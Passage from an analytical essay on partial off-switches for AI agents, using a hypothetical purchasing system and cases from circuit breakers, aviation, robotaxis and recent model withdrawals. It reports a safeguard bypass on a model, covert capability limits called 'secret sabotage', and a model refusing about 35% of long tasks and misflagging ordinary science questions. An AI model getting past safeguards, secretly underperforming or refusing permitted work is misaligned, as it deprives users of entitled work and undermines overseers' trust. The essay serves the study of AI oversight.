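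A magnet effect seems most likely when the limit is close to the market's ordinary swings. Chen recommends wider limits for more volatile markets and triggers based on direct signs of disorder instead of price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly found, in a theoretical model, that a halt triggered by volatility reduces the effect.

If buyers in a purchasing department know that the tenth correction of the system's choices will turn it off, they might hurry orders through after the ninth. They might also stop making corrections, which would be worse because it would hide the fault. The company could reduce both temptations by basing the trip partly on checks that buyers don't control.

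### Triggers for judgment

Much of this experience applies to AI systems. The company can choose a measurable limit in advance, trigger the stop automatically when the system crosses it, and stop only the part that failed. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes looking for a cause while losses grew, and an automatic limit would have made that search less urgent.

The measurement is harder to apply to AI systems. An instrument can measure electric current directly, and an exchange records its own prices, but nothing directly measures the quality of a decision. If the system picks a bad supplier, the first late delivery may come months after the order. A single order to a supplier the system favors could also be sensible, so the bias may appear only across many orders.

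Suppose the system chooses suppliers for 50 orders a week and, after an update, wrongly gives 10 of them to one supplier. Several signals might reveal the change.

The simplest trigger is the override rate, the share of the system's choices that buyers change before the orders go out. Suppose buyers normally change 4% of orders, and the function trips if they change at least 10 of the last 100. At the normal rate, a batch of 100 orders would reach that limit less than 1% of the time. If the system starts making more bad choices and buyers catch half of them, the rate rises to about 14%, and the function will probably trip within two weeks. If buyers catch only a tenth of them, the rate rises to 6%, and the function will probably keep running. The override rate therefore depends on how carefully buyers check as well as on how well the system chooses.

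A second reviewer can provide a more independent signal. Each week, a buyer could choose suppliers for ten random orders without seeing the system's choices. The limit has to allow for normal disagreement, which can be large, as it was among the students in Pochampally's benchmark. If two good buyers usually disagree on 30% of orders, four weeks of checks would produce about 12 disagreements in 40 orders. The bias would raise that to about 18, which is only just outside the range of ordinary chance. A clearer sign would be the system choosing the same supplier in most of the disagreements, which would give the company a good reason to stop it.

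Drift from past decisions shows up sooner. If the favored supplier goes from 10 to 20 orders a week, the company can see it almost immediately. But an honest price cut could cause the same jump. To rule that out, the company can give the system the same 100 old sets of bids every night, several times each because a model's answers can vary. If the choices change by more than the usual variation, the system has changed.

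The comparison should always be with the version the company originally approved. ESMA warns trading firms that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and a comparison with last week's choices would miss that change.

Checking for drift can't reveal a bias that was there from the beginning. To look for one, the manufacturer could swap the suppliers' names on a set of bids and leave everything else unchanged. If the system's choice follows the name, it is favoring the supplier. This test takes minutes and is the closest the manufacturer can get to measuring the fault directly. However, it works only for biases that someone has thought to test, and a supplier's reputation can be a legitimate reason to prefer that supplier.

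Losses are the most concrete signal and often the slowest. They can also have causes unrelated to the system, such as a rise in the price of steel. The company can instead limit the amount of money it has at risk, which it knows immediately. For example, the permission to settle disputes could trip when settlements with any one supplier reach $20,000 in a month. This limit would sometimes stop good settlements, but it would cap the damage even if every test of the system's judgment missed a problem.

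### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate trigger can produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose the supplier-choice function has a serious fault in 1% of weeks, and its trigger trips in 90% of the faulty weeks and 5% of the sound ones. About 85% of the weeks in which it trips would then be false alarms.

Out of 1,000 weeks, 10 would be faulty, and the trigger would catch 9 of them. It would also trip in about 50 of the 990 sound weeks, so only 9 of the 59 trips, or 15%, would come from a real fault. The manufacturer would have two or three false alarms a year, and a company with ten such functions would have one about every two weeks.

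Requiring two triggers to trip in the same week would reduce false alarms. If both had the same accuracy and their errors were independent, they would catch about 8 of the 10 faulty weeks and raise only 2 or 3 false alarms, so 77% of trips would be real. However, the company would miss two faults in ten instead of one. In practice, the triggers' errors would probably overlap, because a sudden change in steel prices could increase overrides and shift orders between suppliers at the same time.

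Whether a 15% chance of a real fault justifies stopping a function depends on how much harm the stop would do. The company can make weak signals more useful by responding to them in stages. ESMA's briefing describes a similar arrangement for trading firms. A soft block warns traders that an order is approaching a limit. They can override it, preferably through an active step such as re-entering the order. A hard block stops the order, and traders can't override it on their own or get around it by splitting the order. In the purchasing system, one weak signal could send the system's choices to a buyer for approval. Two signals together, or a breach of the spending limit, would revoke the permission.

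### Resetting the function

The right reset depends on how the fault is likely to end. Software breakers retry after a short wait because overloaded services often recover on their own. Stock exchanges reopen after 15 minutes, which gives traders time to absorb the news, and they restart with an auction that gathers orders before setting a price. An electrician has to find and fix a short circuit before resetting the breaker, or it will trip again. A biased purchasing function is more like the short circuit, because waiting doesn't remove the bias.

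The manufacturer could first look for the cause and repeat the tests with old bids and swapped names. It could then let the function choose suppliers for live orders without permission to place them, while a buyer compares the choices. If the function still made an unjustified choice 5% of the time, it would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 60 orders in a row without making one. At 50 orders a week, a clean run of 60 would take a little over a week. The manufacturer could then restore permission to place orders, starting with small ones. This procedure resembles the half-open state of a software breaker, but takes weeks instead of seconds.

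Anthropic restored access to the models it withdrew in June 2026 in a similar way. Perez describes a staged return that ended with worldwide redeployment on July 1, after the company had trained a classifier to block the demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards. Most rules on stopping AI lack such conditions for restarting it. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found that none fully specified when a stopped system may resume.

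A company also has to rehearse the reset. The U.S. market runs industry-wide tests of its halts four times a year, and the Working Group recommended that major firms show they can process both the halt and the restart. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges found they had different plans for opening the morning after a 20% fall. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. The manufacturer could trip its own breaker during a quiet week to check that the revoked permissions stop working and that the reset restores only the ones it should.

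## Degraded modes: what keeps running after the stop

After the manufacturer's breaker trips, invoices keep arriving, suppliers keep waiting for answers, and some orders are only half placed. The company needs a degraded mode, a planned way of operating with some functions off. It also has to leave the stopped functions in a safe state, where they cause no further harm.

A system can stop without reaching a safe state. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Perez recounts that the engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes that needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire that evening, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed. The air then slowly leaked out of the brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the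 fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and U.S. regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

The purchasing system could cause a much smaller accident of the same kind. Suppose it is renegotiating a cleaning contract that renews for a year unless the company objects by Friday. If the manager revokes its permission to negotiate on Wednesday and nobody looks at the contract, the company is bound for another year.

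Engineers distinguish two ways of handling a fault. A fail-safe design goes to a safe state, even though this ends the service. In many chemical plants, for example, a loss of power moves the process toward a safe state. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, often with spare equipment or at lower performance. Airliners need this because they can't stop in midair. The manufacturer wants its three high-discretion functions to fail safe and its three bounded tasks to keep running.

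### The Simplex architecture

The closest engineering precedent for a partial off-switch is the Simplex architecture, which lets a complex controller run a machine without anyone having to prove that controller safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts. The complex controller runs the machine most of the time. A simpler controller can keep the machine stable and safe, perhaps at lower performance. A decision module monitors the machine and the complex controller's proposed actions. It switches to the simple controller if an action could lead to danger, and back once the machine is safe and stable. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the complex controller can be a neural network or even a human pilot.

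The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit. A state is recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine within its limits from then on.

Suppose a warehouse cart is heading for a wall at 4 meters per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 2 meters per second squared. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2 × 2) meters, which is 4 meters here. If the cart is still at full speed 1 meter from the wall, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer recoverable because the controller can't stop it in time.

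Switching at 4 meters would be too late if the module checks the cart only every tenth of a second, because the complex controller might speed the cart up between checks. Suppose the cart is 4.5 meters from the wall, moving at 4 meters per second and accelerating at 2 meters per second squared. At the next check it is 4.09 meters away and moving at 4.2 meters per second, so it needs 4.41 meters to stop. The module therefore has to switch whenever a cart moving at 4 meters per second is less than 4.82 meters from the wall.

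The design therefore depends on how well engineers can identify the recoverable states, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also notes. If they count too many states as recoverable, the system switches to the simple controller too late, and if they count too few, it switches when it doesn't need to.

Engineers usually verify the simple controller in advance, but some of the controllers that work best are difficult to verify. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification with checks while the system runs. They proved that the arrangement is safe and used it to prevent collisions among groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands.

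All of this assumes that the decision module and the simple controller keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller, so an operating-system fault that crashes either of the other two parts removes the guarantee. Attackers can also target the safety equipment. Perez describes malware found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017 that could reprogram the controllers meant to bring the plant to a safe state. Investigators discovered the malware only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

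In the purchasing system, the fixed workflow corresponds to the simple controller, and the gateway to the switch. Both need to run on servers and use credentials that the model can't reach. A program can't check whether a supplier is a sensible choice, but it can check the cancellation terms to work out whether a commitment is recoverable. An order that the company can cancel within 48 hours is recoverable for that long, while a signed three-year contract may not be recoverable at all. The gateway could require a buyer's approval for any commitment that the company can't cancel.

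### Flight control laws and Air France 447

Airbus airliners have several degraded modes, each of which gives the pilots more to do. On an A330, computers interpret how the pilot moves the control stick according to a set of rules called a law. Under normal law, the computers prevent the pilot from banking too steeply or stalling the plane, which means raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift. Some failures put the plane into alternate law, which removes the stall protection but keeps a warning. Under direct law, the control surfaces directly follow the stick. If the flight computers fail completely, the pilots still have a basic mechanical backup.

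On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, the autopilot disconnected, and the plane went into alternate law. It was still flyable, but the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the plane climbed and then stalled. The speed readings became valid again within about a minute, but the crew never recovered from the stall, although at one point the warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break. The plane hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

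French investigators found that the two pilots in the cockpit had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The stall warning also misled them. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data, and it started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose and the data became valid.

The change to alternate law worked as intended, but it gave control to people who didn't understand what was happening and had seconds to work it out. A buyer who takes over a negotiation has hours or days, but still needs to know which functions are off, why they tripped, and which of the system's figures to distrust, so a file containing only the system's last recommendation would be a poor starting point.

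### Automated cars that stop themselves

A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it needs its own fallback, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Reaching that condition doesn't guarantee that the car has chosen the least dangerous option.

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her, and stopped about 1.8 seconds after the impact. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. One-twentieth of a second after stopping, the robotaxi began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition, with the pedestrian trapped underneath. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles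 per hour.

Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already moving again. The car might have gone as far as 100 feet. It stopped sooner because the pedestrian's legs made a wheel slip, and the software responded by entering another degraded mode that gradually stopped the car. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from remote staff before moving again. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks after the crash. According to the investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, company representatives tried to show regulators a video of the dragging in their first meetings but did not explain it.

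Pulling over is a sensible fallback for a car with a broken sensor, but in this case it depended on the car assessing the collision correctly, and the car got it wrong. A purchasing system could fail the same way. Suppose its degraded mode automatically cancels every order the system has labeled "nonurgent". If the system used that label to favor one supplier, the cancellations would hurt that supplier's competitors. The fallback should use facts from outside the stopped function, such as the delivery date in the original request.

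On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the street for a reply. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described cars with their hazard lights flashing, and Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

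Waiting for confirmation had worked in smaller outages but failed when one event caused many cars to need help at once. Some robotaxis also blocked others. Staff might have to free particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, and that is hard if the system treats each car as independent. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. Its main technical remedy was to give the cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This reduces the load on people by leaving more of the decision to the car, so it would be unsuitable for a company that had stopped a function because it distrusted that function's decisions.

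The manufacturer's clerk could end up with the same kind of backlog. Suppose the clerk can handle 20 cases a day and already gets 8 unreadable or mismatched invoices. A partial stop adds 17 disputes a day, so the backlog grows by 5 cases a day and reaches 50 after two working weeks. If a jump in steel prices pushes another 30 invoices a day outside the tolerances, the backlog grows by 35 a day. The same jump could also have tripped the breaker, so the extra work and the stop may well happen at the same time.

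### Shutting down in the right order

A chemical plant can be more dangerous during a shutdown than in normal operation, because it may contain hot material that is under pressure or still reacting. If an operator cuts power to a cooling pump while the reaction is still producing heat, the temperature can rise until the vessel bursts. Perez calls the usual solution a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators and automatic equipment bring the plant to a safe state in a set order. Relief valves and physical containment provide further protection if the sequence fails.

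Machine-safety standards define three categories of stop, which differ in what happens to the machine's power.

| Category | What happens to a machine | Equivalent for a purchasing function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Gateways reject all its requests at once |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, and then the power goes off | The program finishes or cancels open work in a set order, then withdraws the credentials |
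| 2 | The machine stops under control, and the power stays on | The function pauses but keeps its credentials |

A saw blade that spins freely after a category 0 stop can be more dangerous than one that a motor brakes before the power is cut, as in category 1. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need category 2, which leaves the power on, so that it doesn't drop the part. But a machine with its power on can start again by mistake, so the standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. For the same reason, pausing the model but letting it keep its credentials isn't enough when the manager distrusts its decisions.

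The manufacturer needs to stop the model immediately (a category 0 stop), but the work it leaves behind needs something closer to a controlled shutdown (category 1). A fixed program and a person should finish that work, since the model might favor the same supplier again if asked to do it.

It may be safer to continue briefly to a better stopping place, as trains do. On modern British trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the alarm goes to the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where people can get out safely. This arrangement depends on telling passengers that somebody has received the alarm. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. Perez reports that about thirteen of them climbed down onto the track when they saw no response and couldn't open the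 doors. Similarly, a supplier whose messages go unanswered might halt deliveries, so the manufacturer's program should send a standard notice with the clerk's name and the date to expect an answer by.

### What a stopped agent leaves behind

An agent's unfinished work can include scheduled tasks, sent messages, half-completed transactions, and agreements still in force, each of which requires different treatment.

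Scheduled tasks are the easiest to stop, if the company can find them. The gateways already reject queued requests that rely on a revoked permission. But the agent may have set a reminder in a supplier's portal or asked a colleague's agent to place an order next Tuesday. If the colleague's agent has its own permission to place orders, revoking the purchasing system's permission won't stop it. The program therefore needs to keep a list of every task the agent hands to someone else.

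Nobody can recall an email once a supplier has read it. If the agent offered to buy 500 lamps at $40 each and gave the supplier until Friday to accept, one of the company's buyers has to withdraw or confirm the offer before then. Otherwise the supplier may accept, which would commit the company to spending $20,000.

Half-finished transactions are the hardest to clean up because undoing the last step isn't always right. Suppose the system was moving an order for 200 desks from one supplier to another. If it was frozen after placing the new order but before canceling the old one, the company would get 400 desks. If it was frozen after canceling the old order but before placing the new one, the company would get none. Software engineers deal with this by recording each step and pairing it with an action that reverses it, such as a cancellation for each order. If a step can't be reversed, a person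 has to decide what to do, and the record should show how long they have.

Existing agreements, such as a cleaning contract, may need no action for months and then need a decision. The company can list them by deadline when it sets up the system, so that nobody has to search for them after a stop.

The program, not the model, should produce the record of all this work. The model could summarize its negotiations in seconds, but the summary might reflect the bias that led to the stop. Perez recommends keeping copies of essential records where an agent can't modify or delete them, and testing whether people can restore them.

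Another remedy is to delay when an action becomes final. Perez suggests that the law could require this for some actions, for example by holding a transfer before settlement or keeping deleted files recoverable. The manufacturer could keep emails in an outbox for an hour if they commit it to a price. Throwing the switch would then freeze the outbox, and a buyer could read the emails in it. The delay would slow every negotiation, so it makes sense only for messages that could do real harm. Perez would also make exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

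### Whether people can still do the work

When any of the manufacturer's three high-discretion functions is stopped, a person takes over. This plan assumes that the clerk and the buyer still know how to do work they may not have done for years.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors in a similar position. In late 2021, four medical centers in Poland introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The AI was used only on certain dates, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

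Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without it. The difference was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and focused without it.

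The study can't establish that AI caused the drop, because it compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI. The number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening program and the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said that the extra workload might explain the result. Some of the drop could also be regression to the mean, since the centers with the highest initial rates had the largest drops.

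Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which was also below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Randomized trials generally find that AI increases detection, so something else may have reduced detection both with and without AI, though the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated AI's benefit because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it.

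If the loss of skill is real, it appeared within months among experts who still did almost half their examinations unaided. A buyer who chooses a supplier by hand once a month would get much less practice.

Evidence from accounting is closer to the manufacturer's situation, although it comes from a single company and the software wasn't AI. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a Finnish firm that had used a program for more than ten years to calculate depreciation on its assets and fill in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to its accountants. The accountants couldn't specify everything the new system needed because they didn't know everything the old one did. They later found that nobody had made a required set of allocations for two years.

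Only three of the people Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed had worked with both systems. One accountant had forgotten how to do the calculations, and another had never learned. They recovered by studying the rules, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet, comparing new results with old ones, and writing manuals. They also took courses and bought advice from the company that made the old program. The manufacturer could prepare for this by listing every step its system performs and keeping its past decisions available to the clerk and the buyer.

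A longer study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes how skill erosion can reinforce itself. People who rely on a dependable system pay less attention to what it does, do less to maintain their knowledge, and check its results less carefully. They then have to rely on it more, and they and their managers may not notice the change. A buyer whose skills had eroded this way would also catch fewer of the system's bad choices, so the override rate might stay too low to trip the breaker.

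The accountants lost skill at work that mostly followed rules. A partial stop gives people practice at choosing suppliers and settling disputes, but the system still reads, matches and pays the invoices. If the company later needs a full stop, its staff may no longer be able to do those routine tasks.

New employees may never acquire the skill. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a randomized trial in which researchers at Anthropic gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about the work, compared with 67% for the others. The trial measured learning over a single task, so it provides little evidence about experienced staff. Yuichi Mori, one of the colonoscopy researchers, told the magazine that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

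### Drills and required fallbacks

Drills help staff maintain their skills and show whether the degraded mode works. After the Air France accident, French investigators recommended regular exercises in manual flying and stall recovery, including at high altitude. In the purchasing department, the weekly blind check of ten orders already gives a buyer some practice. The company could also turn off all three high-discretion functions for a day each quarter and count the cases staff finish and the mistakes they make.

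The company should run at least one of these drills at a busy time, because Waymo's confirmation procedure worked in small outages but failed in a large one. The drill should also include cleaning up unfinished work. For example, the company could put an open offer and a half-completed order in a test account to see whether the clerk finds both before their deadlines.

A company may not spend money on drills and spare staff if much of the harm from a failure falls on other people. Perez therefore proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to maintain a minimum service when AI stops. A hospital might have to keep sorting patients by urgency, and a bank might have to keep authorizing payments. Perez found no such duty in existing law. The AI Kill Switch Act would go part of the way. It directs the Secretary of Homeland Security to consider requiring several measures,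 including a move to "a backup system or an earlier version".

Regulators could also require AI providers to prepare a safe fallback for each important use of a widely deployed model, much as hospitals must have backup power. Suppose many banks use the same model to detect fraud, and its provider learns that copies of the model may be helping thieves. The provider would alert the banks and send their requests to an older, weaker model, using instructions it had already tested. The banks would put more staff on fraud checks until the provider fixed the problem.

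An older model could take over in minutes and provide much more than a minimum service, but it might share the newer model's fault, particularly if the provider trained both on similar data. People and conventional software are less likely to share the fault, but they are slower, and the people may be out of practice. If a rule required only "a fallback", the provider could choose the cheaper kind. For fraud checks, regulators could require both an older model for most of the work and enough trained staff to handle the largest payments without AI.

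### A checklist for the purchasing system

The manufacturer can describe its degraded mode on a single page. The figures below are examples, and each company would have to set its own.

| What to specify | Purchasing system |
|---|---|
| Safe state | The stopped functions can't make offers, place orders or pay settlements, and no contract renews without a buyer's decision |
| What keeps running | Reading invoices, matching them to orders, and paying matched ones under $5,000, all in the fixed workflow |
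| Who takes over | A clerk for disputes; a buyer for supplier choices and negotiations |
| What must be independent of the model | The gateways, the workflow, the log of unfinished work, and the supplier records |
| Limit on commitments before a stop | A buyer approves anything the company can't cancel within 48 hours |
| Order of the stop | Block new requests, freeze the outbox, list unfinished work, finish or cancel it by deadline, and withdraw the remaining credentials |
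| What people need to know | Which functions are off, why they tripped, and which figures may be wrong |
| Notice to suppliers | A standard message the same day, with the clerk's name and a date for a reply |
| Capacity | One clerk for up to 20 cases a day, and a second when the backlog passes 40 |
| Time limit | Ten working days, after which the manager must add staff or narrow the work |
| Practice | Ten supplier choices a week without the system, and a full day each quarter, once a year at a busy time |
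| If the degraded mode fails | A full stop, with a clerk paying urgent invoices directly through the bank |
| Return to normal | The reset tests, then a buyer's review of every commitment made during the stop |

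## What it costs to stop, and how often cost is the obstacle

With part of the purchasing system off, the manufacturer needs some of a clerk's time, negotiates more slowly and probably gets a few worse deals. A full stop would cost much more. The argument for partial off-switches depends on the assumption that the expense of a full stop keeps people from stopping an AI system they distrust. Most of the evidence on the size of such costs comes from AI services that stopped for other reasons, such as a legal order, a privacy dispute or an ordinary outage.

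### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with some of its abilities closed to ordinary users. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the filtered science and security questions and took over when someone seemed to be copying Fable 5's abilities into a competing model. Users received a notice each time. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a handover.

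That average hid large differences between users. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long tasks in a test called Agents' Last Exam. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. A company that used Fable 5 to write advertisements might never have noticed the restriction, while a biology laboratory would have lost most of the new model's benefit.

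Anthropic had also limited the model's usefulness for AI research without telling users. It walked back that policy a day after the launch, when researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Customers can't plan around a hidden restriction, and they may blame their own work for the poor results.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic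 apologized to customers and said all its other models would stay available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. David Sacks, a White House adviser, defended the order, arguing that if the safeguards failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's hacking abilities would have them.

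Customers complained about the ban. More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). They wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the order would cut short a period in which companies were using Mythos to find weaknesses before attackers could. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, quoted a member of the British Parliament who said that the country's hospitals had been piloting the model and no longer could.

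Neither article reports how much work stopped, how much money anyone lost, or whether an attack succeeded because a defender lacked the models. Most users of Fable 5 probably lost little, because they'd had access to the model for only three days and could go back to Opus 4.8. The security teams had more to lose because they were using Mythos for its hacking skills, which the older models didn't match.

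The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Some U.S. organizations had regained access to Mythos 5 slightly earlier, after the government approved it on June 26. A new classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* noted that subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for the first week. Anthropic later rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to let more harmless requests through.

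The withdrawal was a partial stop for Anthropic, which kept selling its older models, but a full stop for anyone whose work needed one of the two new ones. It also went much further than the order required, cutting off American customers from both models too.

We can learn little from the case about whether cost deters people from stopping AI. Officials ordered the stop, but Anthropic bore most of the cost, and it thought the evidence didn't justify a recall.

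### Withdrawing a single feature

Companies have withdrawn single features with much less disruption. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to make images of people after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, including some of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from the Second World War. Gemini kept answering questions and drawing other subjects. Google's head of AI research expected the feature to return within weeks, but it took about six months, and paying subscribers got it first.

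xAI narrowed a feature in stages. In January 2026, after people had used its chatbot Grok to turn photographs of women and children into sexualized images, the company first limited image generation and editing on the social network X to paying subscribers. Free users could still make images in the separate Grok app. Less than a week later, X announced a block on editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and this applied to subscribers too. Grok's text answers continued throughout. The first restriction reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature, but it left the misuse itself available to anyone who paid.

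Regulators can also limit a feature without withdrawing the product. Perez describes the December 2023 recall of about two million Teslas over their Autosteer function. Tesla carried it out without taking any cars off the road, using a software update that added driver-monitoring alerts and restrictions.

All these restrictions targeted a subject or a feature, and none separated judgment from routine work. They suggest that a company can stop one function with little loss if customers can use the rest of the product without it. Supplier selection is harder for the manufacturer to turn off, because someone still has to order supplies such as office chairs.

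Google's long pause also suggests that a less disruptive stop may lead to a slower repair, because a company has less reason to hurry when most of its product still works. More than a hundred executives pressed for the return of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had them back in less than three weeks. But two cases can't establish a pattern, and the repairs were very different.

### Measuring the loss

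Outages of AI services are common, but figures on the damage are scarce. Downdetector, a site where users report faults, received 314,996 reports about Claude in the first quarter of 2026 and roughly 68,000 about ChatGPT on December 2, 2025 alone, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. These figures count complaints, so they rise with the number of users as well as the severity of the fault.

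Individual claims are even less reliable. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley* reports that after a brief outage on February 24, a startup founder claimed productivity in Silicon Valley had fallen by 90%, though he or she hadn't measured it. The article also mentions about 4,700 error reports.

The best measurements come from Italy, whose data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns and let it return in late April. The ban applied to all Italian users at once, whatever their skill or need for the tool, so economists could compare the change in Italian programmers' output with the change in nearby countries. For example, if French output rose by 2% during the ban while Italian output fell by 4%, they would estimate that the ban reduced output by about 6%. They measured output on GitHub, where programmers store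 and share code.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined Italy's ChatGPT ban using data on more than 8,000 professional users in Italy, Austria and France. On the first two business days of the ban, Italian programmers who listed an employer or other organization became about 50% less likely to publish a release (a finished version of a program). Releases then recovered. Only about 2.4% of programmers normally published one on a given day, and the programmers' total activity didn't measurably change. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks, and Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that setting these up had taken time away from work.

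The same economists replaced that result with a larger analysis, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compared more than 36,000 users over four working days before the ban and four after it. Experienced programmers' overall output did not change systematically, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing reported bugs. Less experienced programmers produced more and better work without ChatGPT, and were about 10% more likely to be active on the first two business days after the ban.

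This may be because beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite an analysis in which ChatGPT answered 52% of 517 programming questions incorrectly and users missed the errors 39% of the time. Models have since improved so much that beginners would be unlikely to benefit from a ban today.

A longer comparison found a moderate loss. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Italian programmers' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4% during the ban, equivalent to losing about half an hour of an eight-hour day. Their use of new programming languages, a sign of learning, fell by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found over four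 days.

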